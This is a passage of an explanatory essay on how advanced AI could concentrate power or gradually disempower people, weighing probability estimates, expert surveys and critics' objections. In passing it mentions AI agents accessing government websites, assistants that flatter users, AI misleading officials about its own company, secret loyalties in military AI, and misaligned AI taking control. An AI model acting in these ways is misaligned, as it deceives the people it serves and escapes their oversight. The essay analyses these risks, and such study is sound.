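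People could lose control over their own decisions without a coup or an AI system that has plans of its own. David Duvenaud, a co-author who used to lead a team at Anthropic, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operator told it to do. An operator who sees the danger still has to compete with others who ignore it.

This loss of control might start before AI can replace people entirely. Sharma, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues suggest that people working with AI will first outcompete people working without it. If the work of these human-AI teams does not reflect their human members' values, culture and the economy could drift away from human values while people still have jobs.

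### Could obedient AI keep people in charge?

Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, doubts this argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If AI is obedient, its owners can tell it to invest their money and protect their interests. Voters can tax its profits. AI systems that had to spend everything they earned on computing power could not build up wealth of their own. People with truthful AI advisers would presumably learn that they were losing control while they could still act.

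Kulveit and his co-authors replied that owning capital is less safe than it sounds. When they debated this with Davidson, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments or a pension might starve if they lost them, while a worker who loses her savings can keep earning.

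They also argue that people can keep formal power after losing real control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. The comparison has a weakness, because people with real power tend to notice and resist when somebody is taking it away, as British kings did. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

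The main disagreement is about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit thinks it might serve the institution itself, in which case presidents and ministers would merely approve what it did. If it served the president personally, the country would be a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's instructions. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century before AI takes over.

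Davidson's objection is a persuasive reason to doubt that everyone would lose control, including the owners of AI and the heads of government. It is a much weaker reason to think that other people would keep control. If obedient AI protects the people who command it, and only a few people command the best systems, power becomes extremely concentrated. Most people would then have about as little influence as in the future that Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

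A gradual process also leaves time to respond, as Davidson points out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, since millions of people who were losing their jobs could vote for parties that promised to restrict AI, or they could stop building and supplying datacentres. But this resistance works only while voters and workers still have leverage, and a government that feared a foreign rival might override it.

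### How AI could give people more control

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might help them get more of what they want. A patient who understands her treatment because AI explained it has more control than one who simply trusts her doctor.

Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that cheap expertise could similarly shift power from politicians to citizens. Anyone could ask an AI agent whether the evidence supports a minister's statement, or whether she said the opposite last year. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims. AI could also monitor how they spend public money. In 2016 Brazilian activists started *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them.

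Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions learned more and became better at telling true information from false. They gained about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, though AI may be easier to use. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, people could hardly recognise false claims, probably because those models were instructed to persuade, while the people in this experiment were using AI to find things out.

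AI could also make collective decisions easier. If residents send 10,000 comments on a town plan and an official spends five minutes on each, reading them takes more than 800 hours. AI could read them in an afternoon, group the objections and suggest a compromise. Whoever controlled the summary could leave out inconvenient opinions, but residents could use their own AI to check the summary against the original comments.

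Page thinks this good outcome requires AI agents that serve each user's interests, and enough competition and transparency to stop AI companies from slanting what the agents say. The same technology could let a government assign an agent to watch every citizen for disloyalty. By comparison, East Germany's secret police had one employee or informant for about every 60 inhabitants.

### What decides between the two outcomes

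According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegating decisions becomes an existential danger when people permanently lose the means to change or withdraw that delegation. This is a better test of lost control than the amount of work AI does, because people have always delegated decisions. Amsterdam was only testing its system for checking welfare claims, so it could go back to its old methods. If a city dismissed its welfare staff ten years ago, it may still have the legal right to switch such a system off, but it has nobody who could do the work.

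For an individual, the equivalent is being able to switch assistants and knowing enough independently to notice when the current one is misleading. Competition among suppliers makes this easier, but it doesn't help much if all their assistants flatter users. Developers would therefore also have to measure whether people still agree with a decision months later, not just whether they liked the conversation.

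Citizens also need courts that enforce the law and elections that can remove governments. A voter can use AI to find out that a minister lied, but the minister has little to fear if elections no longer matter. Elected legislatures could pass laws that let every bank keep its human checkers, or that require ministries to keep enough staff to manage without AI. Citizens have to demand such laws while their votes still count, and an AI race gives them less time to do so.

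## How likely the scenario is, and what critics dispute

Whether laws that slow AI or limit a government are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how likely the scenario is. That likelihood can't be worked out from past cases, because nobody has yet controlled AI that could replace most soldiers, officials and workers. All the available numbers are judgements, made in answer to different questions.

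### An estimate of 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem. The LessWrong post also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, which published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of this total. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that the leader of a democratic government joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus considers these routes less likely mainly because a government would notice a company's growing power and could step in. This argument is convincing if the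 government would notice, but less so if the company keeps its best models to itself, or supplies the AI that officials use to learn about the company, as Apex does in Project Fortress.

The two largest routes call for opposite policies. A democracy that fears an autocracy's lead has a reason to hurry and to work closely with its best AI company, which could start the second route. Keeping several AI companies in competition offers limited protection against that route, because a president might take control of all of them.

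The 23 percent figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep someone's opinions consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence about the world. Because nonplus also gives wide ranges, the difference between 23 percent and 15 or 30 percent means little.

The 23 percent figure is also easy to misread because it depends on two conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and that developers have a 60 percent chance of solving alignment if it does. The routes then contribute 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11 percent. With odds of 95 and 90 percent, the contribution rises to about 20 percent, and with 50 and 30 percent it falls to about 3 percent. Two people could therefore agree completely about how rulers might misuse obedient AI and still differ roughly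 sixfold in their estimates of the danger.

The 11 percent excludes other ways people could lose power. The same odds give a 32 percent chance that superintelligence arrives while alignment remains unsolved, in which case the AI itself might take control. A dictator could also do great harm with weaker AI. Better alignment research would raise the 11 percent because AI would be more likely to be obedient. If the chance of solving alignment rose from 60 to 90 percent, the figure would rise to about 17 percent. This is not a reason to oppose the research, which would also reduce the danger from AI that nobody controls.

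Because the threshold is 25 people, the figure excludes rule by a party with 200 powerful members. It also excludes a dictatorship in one country that leaves the rest of the world alone. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how likely authoritarian rule is, and it covers wealth only where wealth brings control.

Another LessWrong post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the probability that present trends lead by default to stable autocracy at more than 50 percent. Its author argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure will not work fast enough as AI displaces workers. A simulation in the post suggests that, under its main assumptions, the chance to intervene closes around 2027, though the author expects some of the post to be wrong. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because a stable autocracy could have more than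 25 people in charge. But they differ widely even though both come from people who already worry about this subject, which is a good reason not to rely on either number.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

A sceptic can argue that the scenario is very unlikely because it requires several steps. If a race, a lasting lead, weaker checks, a seizure of power and a permanent regime each have even odds, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. That figure is correct only if each step still has even odds after the earlier ones have happened. The steps may share causes that make them tend to happen together, in which case the overall chance would be higher.

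For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI advances quickly while institutions are weak. Suppose also that each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of happening under those conditions and a 20 percent chance otherwise. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 16 percent, about five times the sceptic's figure.

Adding up many routes, as the 23 percent estimate does, can produce the opposite mistake. Someone who gives 20 independent routes a 1 percent chance each will get a total of 18 percent. People find it hard to give a vivid story a chance as low as one in 10,000, even when it deserves one, so a longer list tends to produce a higher total.

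*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rejects any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because the importance of each factor varies by route. For instance, people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, so a low autonomy score should not make a coup by human plotters look unlikely. The paper gives no overall probability and asks for separate evidence for each step. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is evidence about the size of a possible lead, but it provides little evidence about whether an army would obey an illegal order.

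### What surveys of experts found

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and can then change their own. The method can remove disagreements that come from misreading a question, and it makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues.

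The experts gave probabilities for different levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They did this first for a future in which governments and companies add no new safeguards, and then for one in which they take practical, cost-effective measures. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical measures |
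|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation came fourth for severity, and third among these five for the likelihood of catastrophe. The exact order means little, because the margin of error for power centralisation's 18 percent runs from 12 to 25 percent. In the last column, practical measures more than halved the estimated danger from competitive dynamics, which include an AI race, but reduced the danger from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert said power centralisation was hard to reduce because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have imagined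 different measures, so this is only weak evidence that making a race safe would be easier than spreading power.

The 18 percent covers much more than the chance of a dictatorship. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and most people would choose it over permanent tyranny. The definition of a catastrophe can change such estimates greatly. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set a far higher threshold, for example 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

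The experts also rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and specialists may think their own subject especially serious. A separate question avoided this problem by asking all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 percent, behind weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8 percent. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Many experts therefore take power centralisation seriously, but more than three quarters left it out of their top three.

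They agreed much more about who would suffer. They reached consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, where consensus means that at least 90 percent of ratings fell within one point of the median. Across all risks, they reached consensus on 81 percent of the cases they rated as extreme vulnerability but on only 14 percent of those they rated as moderate. For nearly all risks, they gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, which for power centralisation would mean relying on the organisations that stand to gain the power.

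In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, including a shift of power that favours authoritarianism. In both groups, people who expected authoritarianism to do great harm tended to expect the same of a war between great powers. The groups did not share this link in their likelihood ratings, so the result does not show a common belief that one would lead to the other.

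Voters considered AI risks in general more likely and more harmful than the experts did. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts would have left this to technology companies. The 120 experts came from 8,000 who were emailed, and those who replied may not have been typical.

### Slow adoption and institutions that adapt

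The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. A hospital or ministry has to reorganise its work before a better model can transform it, and safety rules and liability limit what staff can hand over to a machine. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, legislatures, courts and rival firms will have time to respond before anyone can turn better AI into overwhelming power.

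Progress in 2026 has weakened any version of this argument that assumes AI itself will improve slowly, but adoption has been slower than technical progress. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete rose from minutes to hours within two years, while employment data still show little more than reduced hiring of young people in some occupations.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy is less reassuring about a seizure of power, because a would-be dictator would need AI in the armed forces, the police and some ministries, but not in hospitals or shops. If those organisations adopted AI quickly and everyone else did so slowly, the public would be less able to resist. How reassuring slow adoption is therefore depends on whether security forces adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do. Armies are cautious buyers, but the Pentagon has promised its fastest peacetime change in modern history.

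Institutions don't always use their time well either. The White House accord of September 2026 came days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, but it contained only voluntary promises. Görgen says the accord turned self-regulation from a bet by the companies into state policy. The courts did better when they blocked the wider punishment of Anthropic. This record doesn't support a confident prediction about whether institutions will adapt or fail.

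*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies profiting from automation could pay to block such adaptation. In her interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar worried mainly about speed. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can handle a change that takes 20 years, but not one that takes six months. The normal-technology view is therefore most reassuring if there is no intelligence explosion, but Narayanan and Kapoor's critics mostly expect one.

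### Who profits from talk of AGI

Other critics think the scenario takes the AI industry's promises too seriously. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) analyses statements by leading promoters of AGI and describes them as "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Ordinary hype promises quick results and often ends in disappointment, but almost nobody can check the promises of deep hype now, so investment and attention continue.

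The promise of AGI survives partly because it is vague. A company that makes this promise can change what AGI means, when it will arrive and what it will be used for, whereas a company that promises a better form of insulin can clearly fail and would have trouble recovering. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists benefit from this uncertainty, because they make money by backing companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. The promise is also politically useful. If people believe AGI is inevitable and will decide humanity's future, regulation looks out of date, and the companies building AGI look like the natural choice to manage it.

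Warnings about AI can help sell it, just as promises can, because a technology that might end democracy sounds like a very powerful product. Anthropic's leaked prospectus contained both warnings and promises. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, as when flood insurers warn of floods.

AI progress in 2026 has weakened the technical side of this criticism. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as lacking "technical feasibility", but that is much harder to defend now that AI does a large share of the work at leading laboratories. Some promises have also become easy to check. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be wrong if no such system appears by the end of that year. The criticism still applies to forecasts about "this century", such as the condition in the 23 percent estimate, which remain hard to check.

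The political side of the criticism remains strong, and it supports part of the scenario. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that the venture capital behind AGI concentrates wealth and power and erodes democratic institutions. On this view, investors and companies can escape democratic control without a superintelligence, as long as enough people believe that one is coming. Critics of race rhetoric point out that belief alone could also start a race.

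### Whether power stays distributed by default

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On catastrophic risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed on whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would recover without government help. They also differed in their values, which evidence about the economy would not settle.

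The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the optimists, argued that new discoveries spread so quickly through the technology industry that no single company or country could gain a lasting decisive advantage. He also expected people to develop defences as AI became more dangerous. A personal AI assistant, for example, could block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports him, since the leading companies' public models are close in ability and open-weight models are not far behind. But nobody can yet tell whether he or Cotra is right about what a lead of a few months could become, because the very fast growth in Cotra's argument has not happened.

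Even if LeCun is right, discoveries that spread among technology companies do not necessarily give anyone else power. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* argues that competition might move profits from AI developers to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, but that all of these companies belong to owners of capital. Open-weight models do not fully solve the problem, because running them on a large scale still requires chips and datacentres that a few companies control. This reply is strong on the distribution of income but weaker on dictatorship, since thousands of rival owners could restrain a president better than a single owner could.

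Today's distribution of power is also evidence that power does not automatically concentrate. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than about a quarter of world income and that global income inequality is falling. Page expects AI to help consumers deal with firms, and ordinary people deal with experts, because it spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy had ever fallen while it was richer per person than Argentina was in 1975 (roughly $14,000 in today's money). *Extreme power concentration* mentions this pattern but suggests that Turkey may be an exception.

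All this evidence comes from a world in which governments and companies needed people. Davidson and colleagues think this need spreads power by default, and that AI could remove it. Przeworski's rule is about keeping democracy rather than gaining it. The oil states fit that distinction, since many never became democratic but Norway remained a democracy. The record is therefore a good reason to expect democracies to resist for some time, but a poor guide to what happens after most people's work has lost its value.

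The first people to gain great power also might not keep it. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, another LessWrong post, argues that a leading AI company would be an attractive target for a rogue AI, a power-hungry politician or a ruthless executive, because a few people are easier to threaten or corrupt than many. This is a good objection to stories in which a company's founders rule forever, but it doesn't make the outcome safer for everyone else, because the power stays concentrated when it changes hands.

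### Whether people could still correct it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the question of why elections, courts and other means of correction would fail in a case of permanent disempowerment. That question applies to the whole scenario, not only to coups. The paper describes a "capability–control gap", which is what AI can do minus society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt it. The two have no common unit, so the gap is a way of organising questions rather than a number. A growing gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because existing safeguards might be stronger than they need to be, and a gap may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

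Nvidia's share of the chip market shows that much depends on one company, but it doesn't show that a government could no longer break the company up. That would require evidence about the government, such as whether it has other suppliers and whether officials would carry out a court's order.

Many people who warn about the scenario accept this point. Stead and Hobbs, for example, count the outcome as extreme only if it becomes entrenched. The objection is a good reason to consider permanent rule less likely than temporary rule. But a dictatorship that people overthrow after 40 years can still ruin most of their lives.

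AI progress in 2026 has barely affected this objection. Faster AI leaves less time for correction, but no AI system has yet stopped a country from voting out its leaders or replacing its suppliers.

### Distant tyranny and present abuses

Koçak and colleagues mention critics who think the focus on existential risk distracts from more immediate problems, such as lost jobs and misinformation. The same complaint applies to warnings about a future dictatorship. Police already use surveillance systems against a minority in Xinjiang and protesters in Moscow, and a politician could warn about a future superintelligent tyranny while buying similar systems now.

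Research on extreme power concentration probably takes little away from other work, since *Extreme power concentration* estimates that perhaps a dozen people study it full-time. But public attention to the risk can displace attention to other AI issues, because a newspaper or a parliament can follow only a few AI stories at once. Fear of the future can also do harm directly. For example, people already cite concern about catastrophic misuse as a reason to centralise access to the strongest models, a policy Konwinski opposes.

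The surveys give little support to the idea that people must choose between addressing extreme risks and everyday ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that both experts and voters considered extreme risks less likely but more harmful, and recommend balancing effort among all the risks. Some measures help with both kinds. A law that makes police explain each facial recognition search to a judge protects protesters now and would make a later dictatorship harder to build. Other measures help with only one kind, such as tests for secret loyalties in military AI, which might prevent a coup in ten years but do nothing for someone already imprisoned because of camera surveillance.
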